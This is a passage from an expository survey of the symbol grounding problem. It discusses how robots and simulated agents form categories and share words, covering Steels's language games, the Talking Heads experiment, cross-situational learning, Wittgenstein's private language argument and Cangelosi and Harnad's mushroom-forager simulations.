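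Deb Roy, who built conversational robots at the MIT Media Lab, gave action a larger role. In *Semiotic Schemas*, Roy (2005) argues that an agent's belief that a cup is on the table is grounded when the cup caused the belief, for example through light reaching a camera, and the belief supports predictions about what would happen if the agent acted on the cup. A robot that reaches for the cup and closes its hand on nothing has learned that its belief was wrong. For Roy, grounding is therefore a continuing cycle of perceiving, predicting and acting.

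Roy also required that the agent be able to run this cycle without another agent's help. If someone tells a robot there is a cup on the table, its belief about the cup is not directly grounded. The same is true if the robot saw the cup but can never check on it again. By this standard, a belief about a cup hidden behind a box can stay grounded, because the robot can move the box, but an anchor to a cup that has gone for good cannot. Roy thought beliefs without direct grounding could still be useful, as long as the agent had some directly grounded beliefs on which to build them.

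Vogt's robots meet only half of Roy's standard. The lights caused their categories, but the categories did not predict what would happen if a robot drove towards a light or pushed it. In 1998, Michael Rosenstein and Paul Cohen described a robot whose categories were more closely tied to what it did. It recorded how its sensor and motor signals changed over time, represented short stretches of the signal by their values at successive moments, and grouped similar stretches around stored prototypes. The groups corresponded to events such as chasing, escaping and making contact.

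### Looking, grasping and shaking

People know objects through several senses at once. A bottle has a typical look, feels hard and may slosh when someone shakes it. Tomoaki Nakamura, Takayuki Nagai and colleagues built a robot that forms categories by combining such sensations, a process called multimodal categorisation. The survey *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues, 2015) describes the work.

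The robot picks up an object and turns it in its hand while its cameras take pictures from many directions. It squeezes the object several times and records the readings from pressure sensors in its hand, then shakes the object and records the sound. For each sense, the program sorts the measurements into a limited number of typical features and counts how often each one occurs. It represents the object as three lists of counts, one each for sight, touch and sound.

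The model that groups the objects comes from latent Dirichlet allocation, a method for sorting documents by topic. The method treats a document as a mixture of topics, and a topic as a set of probabilities for words. A sports topic, for instance, makes "goal" and "referee" likely. In Nakamura's version, objects replace documents, categories replace topics, and the counted features replace words. Each category has a separate set of probabilities for each sense. The program receives no labels and searches for the categories that best explain which features occur together.

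This structure lets the robot predict one sense from another. When it sees a new object, it first estimates how probable each category is given the object's appearance. Then it uses the categories to predict the sound:

P(sound | sight) = the sum, over all categories, of P(category | sight) × P(sound | category).

Suppose that, judging by its appearance, an object has a 0.9 probability of belonging to a category whose members rattle 80 percent of the time, and a 0.1 probability of belonging to one whose members rattle 5 percent of the time. The probability that it will rattle is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.73. The robot can make this prediction before it touches the object, then test it by shaking the object. These categories come closer to Roy's standard than Vogt's do because they predict the result of an action.

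According to Taniguchi and colleagues, the robot sorted many household objects into categories similar to the ones people use. In the basic model, the programmer had to set the number of categories in advance, but a later version estimated it from the data. Some versions arranged categories in a hierarchy, with "plastic bottle" under "water container". Others formed categories for attributes such as "soft" and "green" by weighting some senses more than others. The model can also take words as another list of counts, which lets the robot associate a name with a category.

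Taniguchi and colleagues conclude that an agent can form human-like categories without a human symbol system, because what it senses already has some of the structure. The evidence supports this for household objects, but those are an easy case. People make bottles, toys and cans for different purposes, so the objects already differ in appearance, feel and sound in ways that match human categories. Things people did not design, such as stones or mushrooms, would be a stricter test.

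Other robots in the survey used more actions or learned less independently. Jivko Sinapov and colleagues had a robot perform ten different behaviours on 100 objects while it looked, listened and felt, and it learned to sort them into 20 categories that people had supplied. Kuniaki Noda and colleagues trained a deep neural network on a robot's sights, sounds and movements together. The robot could then recall an upper-body movement from what it saw and heard, or retrieve an image from a sound and the positions of its joints.

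### What the designer supplies

All of these machines depend on choices their designers made before any learning began. Vogt matched the heights of his robots' sensors to the heights of the lights, and he wrote the rule for turning sensor readings into features by hand. Two studies from 1999, one by Edwin de Jong and Steels and the other by Belpaeme, showed that a program could learn or evolve such rules, but Vogt's robots did neither. Nakamura's robot formed its own categories, but it did not invent grasping and shaking as ways to learn about objects. Roy wrote that he and his colleagues had designed much of the structure in their robots by hand and used machine learning mainly to set the numbers within it.

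The philosophers Taddeo and Floridi (2005) treat this as a general difficulty in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*. They argue that a network that learns without labels still needs built-in biases and feature detectors, and that someone has to check whether the groups it finds make sense. They conclude that the grounding comes from the designer. But checking a robot's categories is different from supplying them. Nakamura's robot formed its groups without using people's categories, so comparing them afterwards only measured how similar the two were. The objection would be stronger if the researchers had adjusted the model until its groups matched theirs. The built-in features are harder to dismiss because they limit which categories a robot can form. Without its light sensor, the brightness agent could not have learned to tell dark things from bright ones, however many games it played.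 But evolution gave people eyes and ears in much the same way, and few would conclude that human words are therefore ungrounded.

Designers also supply the goals. An animal needs to tell food from poison, but Vogt's robots needed to tell lights apart only because their program made them play a game about lights. Vogt and Divina's definition suggests that a category has to matter to the agent to count as a meaning, and the robots' categories had a function only within the game.

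Learned features have largely replaced hand-designed ones. Taniguchi and colleagues reported in 2015 that deep neural networks could learn high-level features from unlabelled images. Many roboticists now use large models trained on images, text and recorded movements, whereas earlier researchers wrote separate programs to detect, categorise and name objects. People still choose the robot's sensors, training data and tasks.

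## How does a group of agents come to share grounded symbols?

Vogt's robots learned to tell four lights apart almost every time, but they took longer to agree on names for them. A robot that hears a new word cannot see which category the speaker connects with it, so it has to guess. Any use of a new word fits many possible meanings, a problem that philosophers and linguists call referential indeterminacy.

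### Quine's rabbit

In his 1960 book *Word and Object*, W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any the linguist knows. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the speaker could have meant "white", "animal", "dinner", or "it is going to rain".

The linguist can rule out some of these meanings by pointing at things, asking "Gavagai?" and noting whether people agree. If they agree about a sleeping brown rabbit but not about a running white dog, the word does not mean "white", "animal" or "running".

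Other meanings, such as Quine's "undetached rabbit parts", fit the results of every test of this kind. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit, so the linguist cannot point to one without pointing to the other. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one would help, but the linguist would first have to find out which local expression means "the same", and that expression could also be translated in more than one way. Quine concluded that what people say and do never completely settles what their words refer to.

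The robots and simulated agents in this section face an easier problem because they have a limited number of categories. An agent with no category for undetached rabbit parts can't take a word to mean that. It only has to choose between the categories it has, such as the colour, size and position of the object in front of it. People may avoid Quine's stranger possibilities in a similar way, since learners tend to take a new word as the name of a whole object.

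### The guessing game

In 1996 Steels introduced simulations in which agents that start with no shared words develop them by playing language games. The main kind is the guessing game. The version in Vogt and Coumans (2003), *Investigating social interaction strategies for bootstrapping lexicon development*, works as follows.

1. The program picks two agents at random, one as speaker and one as hearer. Both see the same few things, called the context.
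2. The speaker chooses one of these as the topic, but does not reveal which.
3. The speaker searches its memory for words linked to the topic and utters the one with the highest score. If it has no word, it makes up a random string of letters and stores it with a score of 0.01.
4. The hearer searches its own memory for meanings of this word that fit the context, and guesses the one with the highest score.
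5. The two agents find out whether the hearer guessed the topic. If it guessed wrong or did not know the word, it learns what the topic was and stores the word with that meaning, also with a score of 0.01.
6. Both agents adjust their scores.

After a success, each agent moves the score of the link it used between word and meaning a tenth of the way towards 1. It also multiplies the scores of rival links by 0.9. Rival links connect the same meaning to another word, or the same word to another meaning. After a failure, an agent that used a link multiplies that link's score by 0.9.

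Suppose an agent has two words for red, "wabo" with a score of 0.5 and "tilu" with 0.4. After one successful game with "wabo", the scores are 0.55 and 0.36, and after a second, they are about 0.60 and 0.32. The gap has nearly tripled, and the agent is less likely to say "tilu" again.

The same rule makes a whole group settle on one word. Suppose ten agents all know both words, and six of them prefer "wabo". An agent that prefers "tilu" will hear "wabo" from six of its nine possible partners, while one that prefers "wabo" will hear "tilu" from only four. Each successful game moves the hearer's scores towards the word just heard, so agents are more likely to switch from "tilu" to "wabo" than the other way round. Once one agent switches to "wabo", seven agents say it, and the remaining three hear it even more often. If the group had started with five agents preferring each word, chance would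 sooner or later have given one word a majority.

Steels and Vogt described a positive feedback loop in which agents use a word more often when it succeeds, and it succeeds more often when more agents use it. They found that one word typically begins to dominate quite abruptly. No agent needs to know which words the group as a whole is using, and the dominant word doesn't have to be better than the alternatives.

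Vogt and Coumans tested the game with ten agents, 100 meanings and five meanings in each context. The agents started without any words, and after about 10,000 games they understood each other every time. By then an average agent had taken part in 2,000 games, or about 20 for each meaning. Early on, the group used many more than 100 words, but it ended up with roughly one for each meaning.

The program supplied these agents' meanings in advance and gave the hearer the exact meaning the speaker intended, so the agents had to develop only the words.

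### The Talking Heads experiment

Steels's best-known experiment removed both of these aids. Its first run lasted from 27 June to 3 October 1999, as part of an art and science exhibition in Antwerp (Steels 2015, *The Talking Heads experiment*). *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, by Steels, Kaplan and colleagues, describes the set-up and the results.

Each site had two cameras that could turn, facing a whiteboard with coloured geometric shapes. The agents were programs that could travel over the internet between sites in cities such as Paris, Brussels and Tokyo, using the cameras at each site as bodies. Two agents could play a guessing game only when they were at the same site.

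Each agent began with no categories or words, and measured the colour, brightness, size and position of each shape. If a speaker had no category that set the topic apart from the other shapes, it made one by dividing the range of one of its measurements, as in Steels's discrimination game. Some words came to stand for several categories at once, such as "malewina", which could mean something high up, far to the left and not very red.

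The hearer guessed by turning its camera towards a shape. If this was the wrong one, the speaker turned its own camera towards the topic. This showed the hearer which shape the speaker meant, but not which category. If the topic was a red triangle on the left and the other shape was a blue square on the right, the new word could mean "red", "triangle" or "left". The agents narrowed these down by preferring whatever difference stood out most. If two differences stood out equally, a speaker chose the one it had the stronger word for.

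During the first run the agents played 400,000 games, and the population grew to just under 2,000. They created 8,000 words and 500 concepts, but relied mainly on about 100 words for concepts such as up, left, green and large. A shared vocabulary appeared within a few days and lasted until the end of the run, even though new agents kept arriving and the equipment sometimes failed. On average an agent took part in only about 400 games, so most pairs of agents can never have met.

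Steels and colleagues tracked individual words and found that "wogglesplat" displaced its rivals for one meaning over 90,000 games. The word "bozopite" had two competing meanings, large in area and large in width. Wide shapes usually have a large area too, so agents with different meanings for the word could understand each other for a long time. The difference became apparent only when agents met shapes that were tall but narrow, and eventually one meaning won. This ambiguity resembles that of "gavagai", except that the agents' world contained shapes that could resolve it.

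The games also selected which categories spread. Agents could make fine distinctions based on small differences in light, but other agents rarely adopted these, because the light on a shape looks different from another position. The agents' most-used words included eight for colours and positions, which stay fairly stable when the viewpoint changes. Steels and colleagues argued that concepts therefore shape a language and the language shapes the concepts in return. Steels later tested this idea more directly in an experiment on colour names.

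The experiment depended heavily on pointing. When a camera went out of alignment, the agents misread each other's pointing, and these errors destroyed their shared vocabulary. In a separate simulation with 20 agents and ten meanings, Steels and Kaplan made the pointing highly unreliable, and no shared vocabulary formed until they made it reliable. When they made it unreliable again, the agents still understood each other almost as well as before. So agents need good evidence of what others mean while they are building a vocabulary, but they need it much less once they have one.

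The group also has to be stable enough for newcomers to learn its words. In another simulation, a group of 20 agents kept its vocabulary when the program replaced one agent every 100 games, but the vocabulary collapsed when it replaced one every ten games. Similarly, too many agents joined at the start of the second run of the Talking Heads, which began in January 2000, and a shared language formed only after a difficult initial period.

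Steels and colleagues concluded that a group can develop a vocabulary without central control, innate concepts or any theory of what is in other agents' minds. Their evidence for the absence of central control is strong, because no agent or program had an overview of the language. But members of the public could log in and teach the agents words, and the programmers had given all the agents the same kind of sensors and the same method of forming categories. When Steels and colleagues tried other methods, such as prototypes, the agents' categories differed more and the group had more trouble agreeing on words. The agents also cooperated and followed the rules of the game because they were programmed to. Steels and colleagues regarded the origin of such shared routines as an open problem.

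### Learning from many situations

Children often hear words when nobody is pointing at anything or correcting them. They could still learn what a word means from what stays the same across the situations where they hear it. If someone says "gavagai" first when a white rabbit is running and later when a brown rabbit is asleep, "rabbit" fits both situations, and "white" fits only one. This is called cross-situational learning. In *A computational study of cross-situational techniques for learning word-to-meaning mappings*, Siskind (1996) turned the idea into a precise algorithm, and Vong and Lake (2022) have since modelled it with neural networks that learn from words and images together.

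Vogt and Coumans built a version of the guessing game that relied on this method alone. They called it the "selfish game", because the agents did not check whether they had understood each other. Kwisthout, Vogt and colleagues (2007), in *Joint Attention and Language Evolution*, later called that name inappropriate and used "cross-situational learning game" instead. The hearer never finds out what the topic was. It only counts how often each meaning has been present when it heard each word. The score of a meaning *m* for a word *w* is

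P(*m* | *w*) = U(*w* and *m*) / U(*w*),

where U(*w* and *m*) is the number of times *w* and *m* have occurred together, and U(*w*) is the total of such counts for *w* over all meanings.

Suppose a hearer has heard a word in ten games, always with the same intended meaning. Each context contained five meanings, for a total of 50. The right meaning appeared every time, so it scores 10/50, or 0.2. Any other meaning will usually have appeared at most once, so it scores 0.02 or less. One learner can therefore identify a word's meaning quite quickly if speakers use the word consistently.

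A group that starts without any words does not provide this consistency, because different agents invent different words for the same thing. With ten agents, the players of the cross-situational game understood each other more than 90 percent of the time after 50,000 games, but they kept using their own words. Vogt and Coumans measured coherence, the average rate at which agents would choose the same word for a meaning. It reached 1.00 in the guessing game but stayed near 0.05 in the cross-situational game, where the group used about 350 words for its 100 meanings.

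The counting rule explains much of this. A speaker knows the topic, so it counts only that meaning. A word that an agent invented and has never heard from others therefore scores 1 for its meaning, while a word it has heard many times in contexts of five meanings scores only about 0.2. Each agent has little reason to switch to another agent's word, and no feedback on success or failure pushes it to do so. In their own simulations, Steels and colleagues similarly found that agents need to test whether their words work, and that learning from statistics alone gives them no reason to agree on an efficient vocabulary.

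In the cross-situational game, two agents understood each other 98.5 percent of the time, but 20 agents did so only 62.7 percent of the time after the same number of games. Coherence was 0.83 with two agents and 0.02 with 20. In the guessing game, agents reached 100 percent understanding at every group size that Vogt and Coumans tried.

Vogt and Coumans found that they could improve the cross-situational game by adding generations. Five adults did all the speaking and five learners did all the listening. After 10,000 games the adults left, the learners became adults, and new learners arrived. By the tenth generation, coherence had risen to about 0.85. Learners heard a small, unchanging set of speakers, and if one word was slightly more common than the alternatives, they were more likely to use it when they became speakers. With 20 agents, however, understanding reached only 84.3 percent.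 They concluded that people can probably learn an existing language this way, but that a group inventing a new one needs joint attention or corrective feedback.

### A hundred agents in a virtual world

Vogt and Divina studied agents that sometimes find out what a speaker meant. This is more realistic than the guessing game, in which hearers always find out, or the cross-situational game, in which they never do. The agents lived in a virtual world built for a European project called New Ties, where they moved around, ate plants, had offspring and died. The program gave them their categories and noise-free perception, and the researchers switched off its discrimination game, so the simulation isolated the social part of the problem.

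The world contained five types of object with 26 perceptual features in all. An agent perceived five features of each object, such as its colour, shape and distance, or six if the object was another agent. Each word stood for one feature. The agents had no words at birth.

An agent spoke by picking an object in its view and naming one to five of its features, fewer if the listener was young. Sometimes it also pointed to the object. Pointing showed the listener which object the speaker meant, but a new word could still stand for any of five or six features. The anthropologist in Quine's story has the same problem after seeing the rabbit.

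When the speaker did not point, the hearer had to consider the features of everything it could see. The object the speaker meant might not be in view, because the two stood in different places and the speaker did not check which way the hearer was facing.

Each agent kept two numbers for every link between a word and a meaning. The association score σ recorded how well the link had worked, according to feedback. The probability P recorded how often the word and the meaning had occurred together, which allowed the agent to learn across situations. To choose between links, the agent combined them into an association strength:

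strength = σ + (1 − σ)P.

If σ is 0.8 and P is 0.3, the strength is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. If σ is 0.1 and P is still 0.3, the strength is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. An agent therefore relies mostly on feedback when it has good feedback on a link, and mostly on its counts when it has little. Vogt and Divina used both because earlier work had shown that scores like σ lead to faster learning when there is feedback but work badly when there is none.

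A hearer that met a new word linked it to every meaning it could have. It did not treat them all equally, however. Vogt and Divina built in the principle of contrast, the idea that people expect a new word to mean something that their other words do not. For a new word, the starting score of each meaning was

σ = (1 − the highest score that any existing word has for this meaning) × 0.1.

In one example, an agent already knows two words. The first scores 0.8 for meaning A and 0.2 for B, and the second scores 0.1 for A and 0.7 for B. The agent then hears a third word when A, B and C are all possible meanings, and it has no word for C. The new word's starting scores are (1 − 0.8) × 0.1 = 0.02 for A, (1 − 0.7) × 0.1 = 0.03 for B, and (1 − 0) × 0.1 = 0.1 for C. The agent favours C at first but can later settle on another meaning.

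The hearer could also signal success or error to the speaker, but this feedback was unreliable. If the speaker pointed, the hearer checked whether its interpretation matched the object. If they did not match, the hearer attributed the error to itself, unless its score for the link was above 0.8, in which case it attributed the error to the speaker. If the speaker did not point, the hearer assumed it had understood when its score was above 0.8, and otherwise assumed success or failure at random. Unlike in the guessing game, the agents never compared what they had meant, so a hearer could signal success after a misunderstanding.

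Each simulation ran for 36,500 time steps, slightly longer than an agent's maximum lifespan, with an average of about 110 agents. Vogt and Divina ran every version ten times and averaged the results. In a typical simulation, the agents sent more than 700,000 messages. Speakers pointed in 44 percent of the games, hearers gave feedback in 12 percent, and neither happened in 48 percent.

Vogt and Divina counted a game as a success only if the hearer found the exact meaning the speaker intended. A hearer that guessed at random would have been right at most one time in five, and less often if nobody pointed and it could see many things. Accuracy rose to about 60 percent within the first 2,000 steps and stayed there. Towards the end, the whole population used about 50 words, or roughly two for each feature. Each agent remembered about 250 words but had heard many of them only once or twice. An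 agent did not meet all the others, and it was unlikely to talk with even half of them often enough to align their words directly, so the vocabulary seems to have spread through the population.

To find out what each mechanism contributed, Vogt and Divina removed them one at a time.

| Mechanism removed | What agents could no longer do | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing | Narrow the meaning down to one object | Large drop |
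| Cross-situational learning | Count which meanings occur with a word | Large drop |
| Feedback | Adjust scores after a game | Little change (p = 0.0526) |
| Principle of contrast | Favour meanings that have no word yet | Little change (p = 0.0177) |

The large drops occur because pointing reduces the possible meanings from as many as 26 to five or six, and counting across situations then picks out the right one. Kwisthout and colleagues found something similar when they gave ten cross-situational learners different kinds of joint attention, in which two agents knowingly attend to the same thing. Agents that could follow and direct each other's attention developed a shared vocabulary much faster than agents that could only check what they were both attending to, or that relied on corrective feedback. However, Vogt worked on both studies, and both used the same kind of model, so they are not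 independent evidence that people learned to talk in this way.

The small effects are better evidence of how Vogt and Divina implemented feedback and contrast than of how the two work in general. The principle of contrast gives C a head start of only 0.08 over A. If P is 0.5 for both, C's strength is 0.55 and A's is 0.51, and a few more observations can reverse the order. Vogt and Divina suspected that the initial difference was too small and had only a brief effect. Removing the principle still had a statistically significant effect by the usual standard, while the effect of removing feedback just missed significance.

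Feedback probably made little difference because it was both rare and unreliable. In an earlier simulation, *Perceptually grounded lexicon formation using inconsistent knowledge*, Divina and Vogt varied the amount of feedback from none to feedback after every game. The feedback told the hearer what the topic was. Ten agents formed their own categories from the colour, shape and position of objects, and speakers and hearers saw only some of the same objects. More feedback made the agents learn faster and understand each other better, but it helped them choose the same words only if they received it in at least half of the games. With less feedback, they agreed on words less than agents that received none. Divina and Vogt thought that a small amount of feedback conflicted with the other cues without being strong enough to replace them. The 12 percent in the later simulation was far below half,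 and that feedback could also be wrong.

In the guessing game of Vogt and Coumans, by contrast, feedback was always correct, and agents reached perfect understanding. Agents did equally well in the game where speakers identified the topic in advance, so it did not matter whether the hearer learned the meaning before or after it guessed. Kwisthout and colleagues object that handing over the exact meaning is unrealistic and can make the word redundant. Two people who attend to an object together share the object, but not a private category such as its colour. The perfect scores therefore show what happens when a group has no indeterminacy to deal with, not how people deal with it.

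### Is the social problem harder?

Vogt and Divina claim that social grounding is probably harder than physical grounding. If social grounding includes physical grounding, as it does for Cangelosi, this is true almost by definition. A more interesting question is whether agreeing on words is harder than forming the categories those words name.

Their simulation cannot answer that question because its categories are ready-made. A fair comparison would need the same agents in the same world, with noisy senses and the discrimination game switched on. The different experiments do indicate what makes social grounding hard.

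| Experiment | Categories | What the hearer found out | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogt and Coumans, guessing game, 20 agents | Given in advance | The exact meaning | 100% |
| Vogt and Coumans, cross-situational game, 20 agents | Given in advance | Only the five possible meanings | 62.7% |
| Vogt and Divina, about 110 agents | Given in advance | Often the object, never the exact feature | About 60% |
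| The same researchers, exact meanings handed over | Given in advance | The exact meaning | 97% |
| Vogt's two LEGO robots | Formed by the robots | Whether both had meant the same light | Just under 80% |

The experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but Vogt and Divina's model gives a fairly clean contrast. When the hearer received the exact meaning, accuracy rose from about 60 to 97 percent. The remaining problems, such as different agents inventing different words, lowered accuracy by only a few points. The hard part is therefore working out what other agents mean, and agreeing on words is fairly easy for a group whose members can do that.

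How well agents can tell what a speaker is referring to depends on their bodies and surroundings. Steels and Vogt's 1997 robots had no arm or finger to point with, so the speaker turned towards the topic while sending out infrared beams in four directions. The hearer counted the beams that swept past to work out roughly which quarter of the surroundings the speaker was facing. In the Talking Heads experiment, a misaligned camera was enough to ruin a vocabulary, and Vogt's LEGO robots did not always detect the same lights. In these cases a physical difficulty made the social problem harder, so calling the problem purely social would be misleading.

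Vogt and Divina's claim also depends on the number of agents and words. *Why is scaling up models of language evolution hard?*, a 2021 conference paper, argues mathematically that models of language evolution, as currently formulated, are computationally intractable. If so, nobody can know whether results from small simulations would hold for anything like a human language. Van Trijp (2022), in *On Scaling and Models of Language Evolution*, replied that the argument applies only to models in which each learner must choose a whole language from an astronomically large set of possible ones. In a language game, agents adjust particular words after particular conversations, so they never face that choice.

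Van Trijp answers the mathematical objection, but language games have also had practical problems with scale. In the doctoral thesis *Lexicon Formation in Autonomous Robots*, Loetzsch tested the usual models first in simulation and then with humanoid robots that looked at toys and other objects. The models scaled poorly and could not cope with what the robots perceived. Two robots that look at the same toy from different sides get different measurements, so they may connect a word with different categories even after one of them has pointed to the toy.

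Loetzsch let agents gradually reshape the meaning of a word as they used it, whereas agents in earlier models chose between fixed meanings. Agents with such flexible words can understand each other without meaning exactly the same thing. The agents in the Talking Heads experiment also did this to some extent. Their words and categories were never identical, but two agents could use a word differently for a long time before they saw a shape that exposed the difference.

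## Can either kind of grounding do without the other?

By Cangelosi's definition, social grounding cannot occur without physical grounding. But a definition cannot settle whether an agent that never met another could give a word a meaning, or how much someone could learn about horses, elms or the colour red from other people's words alone. Philosophers have debated the first question since the 1950s. Evidence on the second comes from studies of simulated mushroom pickers, dictionaries and people blind from birth.

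### Where meaning starts

In *Symbol Grounding and the Origin of Language* (2002), Harnad puts perception first. He calls learning by trial and error "toil" and learning from what others tell us "theft". Theft is quicker and safer, but a description only helps someone who already knows what its words mean, so people must learn at least some categories without being told. But Cangelosi and Harnad, in *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil*, hold that people get the vast majority of their categories from other people's descriptions. These descriptions combine categories that somebody either inherited or first learned by looking, touching and making mistakes.

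Others think that meaning is social from the start. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that the meaning of a word is, in most cases, its use in the language. He pointed out that naming something already relies on a shared practice. If someone points at two nuts and says "that is called two", a listener might take "two" to be the name of this group of nuts. To understand, the listener has to know that "two" is a number, and people learn what numbers are for by counting things with others. Cowley's view that other people help to form a child's categories is similar.

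Geert-Jan Kruijff applied a similar idea to robots in *Symbol Grounding as Social, Situated Construction of Meaning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2013). A person and a robot working together experience their surroundings very differently, so neither can assume that the other has the same category in mind. Kruijff proposed that they construct a meaning together, and that the robot should reason about whether its partner understands it the same way. This is close to Clark and Brennan's common ground, except that Kruijff sees reaching a shared understanding as part of symbol grounding.

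Steels takes a third position, that categories and words shape each other. *The role of language in learning grounded representations* compares two ways of building an agent. The first is to let it form categories and attach words later, which seems easier because it splits the problem in two. But an agent that looks for clusters in its sensor readings can usually find several ways to group them, and some useful categories don't form clusters at all. Agents that learn separately may therefore end up with incompatible categories. Steels preferred to have them learn categories and words together, as a child does who hears "ball", asks for a ball, and sometimes brings the wrong thing. In each exchange the child learns about both the word and which objects are balls.

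Taniguchi describes this influence as a loop. Agents build a symbol system from what they perceive and what they tell each other, and the system then constrains how each agent categorises and speaks.

### A speaker with nobody to talk to

Wittgenstein's private language argument is the best-known objection to the idea that one person could create meaning alone. He imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary on every day a certain sensation occurs. Nobody else can observe the sensation, and the writer can't define "S" in ordinary words, so the writer concentrates on the sensation and resolves to call it "S" from then on. When something similar happens later, the writer can rely only on memory to decide whether it is S again, and nothing can show that the memory is wrong. In such a case, Wittgenstein says, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", which means that there is no such thing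 as being right. He compares checking one memory against another to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

The objection applies quite well to an agent that only plays discrimination games, because only its own sensor readings determine whether it succeeds. It can put the same object in a different category in a later game, as Vogt's LEGO robots often did, and still succeed.

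An agent that acts on its categories is in a better position, because the results of its actions can reveal its mistakes. If a forager living alone eats a mushroom it took to be harmless and becomes ill, it can discover the error without another speaker pointing it out. It then has a reason to look for a feature that distinguishes such mushrooms from harmless ones.

So far, the illness has corrected only the forager's category. It shows that eating the mushroom was a mistake, but not that calling it "wabo" would have been. However, a word can also guide action. Suppose the forager scratches a sign on trees near poisonous mushrooms to remind itself to avoid them. If it marks the wrong tree, it may avoid good food and go hungry, and if it forgets what the sign means, it may poison itself. So even a private name can have consequences that its user doesn't control.

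Wittgenstein's diary writer has no such check, because nothing outside the writer depends on "S". Wittgenstein argued against the possibility of a language that nobody else could understand because its words refer to experiences only the speaker can know. The forager's sign is private only because nobody else happens to be there. A visitor who watched long enough could learn what it means, and an engineer could inspect a robot's categories. The argument therefore does not rule out a solitary agent whose words refer to mushrooms, stones or lights.

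Saul Kripke argued more broadly in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that a person's past uses of a word fit many different rules for using it in future. Suppose the forager has only ever applied its sign to poisonous mushrooms with spots. The sign could mean "poisonous" or "spotted", and eating a harmless spotted mushroom might help to settle which. But it could also mean "poisonous if found before next spring, and harmless afterwards", which fits every use so far. On Kripke's reading, nothing about an isolated person determines which rule they follow. We can speak of someone using a word correctly only because a community compares its members' answers.

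A community doesn't obviously escape the difficulty. Its members have also used the word only a limited number of times, and their past uses fit the same strange rules. Kripke thought that their agreement gives them a practice of correcting each other, and that talk of right and wrong belongs to this practice. He did not claim that they settle the matter by discovering some further fact. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker rejected this as a reading of Wittgenstein, arguing that someone alone can follow a rule if they use it regularly and can correct themselves.

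The philosopher A. J. Ayer objected in 1954 that every check has to stop somewhere. A speaker who asks a friend whether a tree is a beech must hear the answer correctly and recognise the words, usually without checking those steps too. If we trust recognition here, it is hard to say why we should never trust it in a person living alone. Other people make errors easier to find, because their memories fail at different times from ours. But the forager's case shows that a person can also find errors without them, and I see no sound argument that physical grounding is impossible without society.

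### Learning from hearsay

Cangelosi and Harnad tested the opposite case, learning from words, in a simulated world of mushrooms. A grid of 400 squares held 40 mushrooms of four kinds. Foragers had to eat those with black spots on top and mark the location of those with a dark stalk. If a mushroom had both features, they had to eat it, mark its location and return there later. Mushrooms with neither feature required no action. Three other features varied at random, and the foragers had to learn to ignore them.

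A small neural network controlled each forager. It received the direction and features of the nearest mushroom, and sometimes another forager's calls (EAT, MARK and RETURN). It produced a movement, an action and a call. After each action, a learning procedure compared the network's output with the correct output and adjusted its connections. Each generation had 100 foragers, and the 20 that did best each had five offspring. The offspring inherited slightly altered versions of their parents' starting connections, but nothing their parents had learned.

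For 200 generations, the foragers learned only to eat and to mark. For the next ten, they also learned to return, in a second stage of life. Toilers learned this from the mushrooms' features, as before, while thieves learned it from calls alone, without receiving the features. The best thieves correctly returned to an average of 54.7 mushrooms, and the best toilers to 44.1. The difference was consistent across ten runs. When Cangelosi and Harnad put 50 thieves and 50 toilers in one population and let the most successful reproduce, only thieves were left after fewer than ten generations.

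This is some evidence that hearsay can beat experience, but the thieves had an easier task. Toilers had to work with five features, three of them irrelevant, whereas thieves heard only calls that left out the irrelevant ones. Good descriptions arguably do this too, but real speakers also make mistakes and sometimes lie, which would make theft less advantageous.

The simulation does not test whether theft needs a base of toil, because every forager spent the first stage of its life learning to eat and mark from the mushrooms' features. For that claim, Cangelosi and Harnad rely on Harnad's older argument that definitions are circular unless some words already have meaning. A thief without this early learning might well have learned to return whenever it heard the right calls, but it would have had no way to recognise the mushrooms when it heard no calls.

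The toilers also had more help learning than the word "toil" suggests. Cangelosi and Harnad describe their learning as trial and error with feedback from the consequences, but the learning procedure gave each forager the correct answer after every action. A real forager that became ill would know it had made a mistake, but not which feature it should have noticed or what it should have done instead. The simulation therefore offers little support for the claim that feedback from the world can replace a teacher.

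### From a few words to many

If theft can ground a word, someone who learns the word only from a description should then be able to recognise the thing itself. Harnad expected this of someone who had only read that a zebra is a striped horse. Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad tested this in the networks that had learned to sort and name circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles. The networks then learned the higher-level names "symmetric" and "asymmetric" from combinations of the names they knew, without seeing any shapes. With suitable designs and training, the networks could apply the new names to images, which showed that grounding had passed from the old names to the new ones.

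Cangelosi and Riga extended grounding transfer from shapes to movements in *An Embodied Model for Sensorimotor Grounding and Grounding Transfer* (2006). A simulated robot learned the names of simple actions by imitating another robot, and then received descriptions of more complex ones. It could learn, for instance, that "grab" means closing the left and right arms together. Cangelosi explains that the robot internally re-enacts the actions it already knows and merges the results into a new one. This links the new word to the robot's own movements, even though nobody has demonstrated the action.

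These examples work because the new category is a simple combination of old ones, but many categories are not. The description "a medium-sized brown bird with a slightly curved beak" uses only familiar words but fits several species, and a reader might need to see a few examples to tell them apart.

Researchers including Harnad have used dictionaries to estimate how many words a person would have to learn directly. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2016) treats a dictionary as a network linking each word to the words it helps define. If a dictionary defines "zebra" as "striped horse" and uses "zebra" in no other definition, anyone who knows "striped" and "horse" can learn "zebra" from the dictionary, so we can remove it. Other words may then no longer define anything, and we can remove those too. When Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues repeated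 this until no such words were left, about a tenth of the dictionary remained.

The remaining words define each other in circles. If "big" means "not small" and "small" means "not big", someone who knows neither cannot learn them from the dictionary, but someone who knows one can learn the other. The smallest set of words that allows a reader to learn all the others is therefore the smallest set that breaks every circle. This set turned out to be about one percent of the dictionary, or 500 words in a dictionary of 50,000. There can be several such sets, because either "big" or "small" would do in this example. Every dictionary that Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues studied had a huge number of equally small sets.

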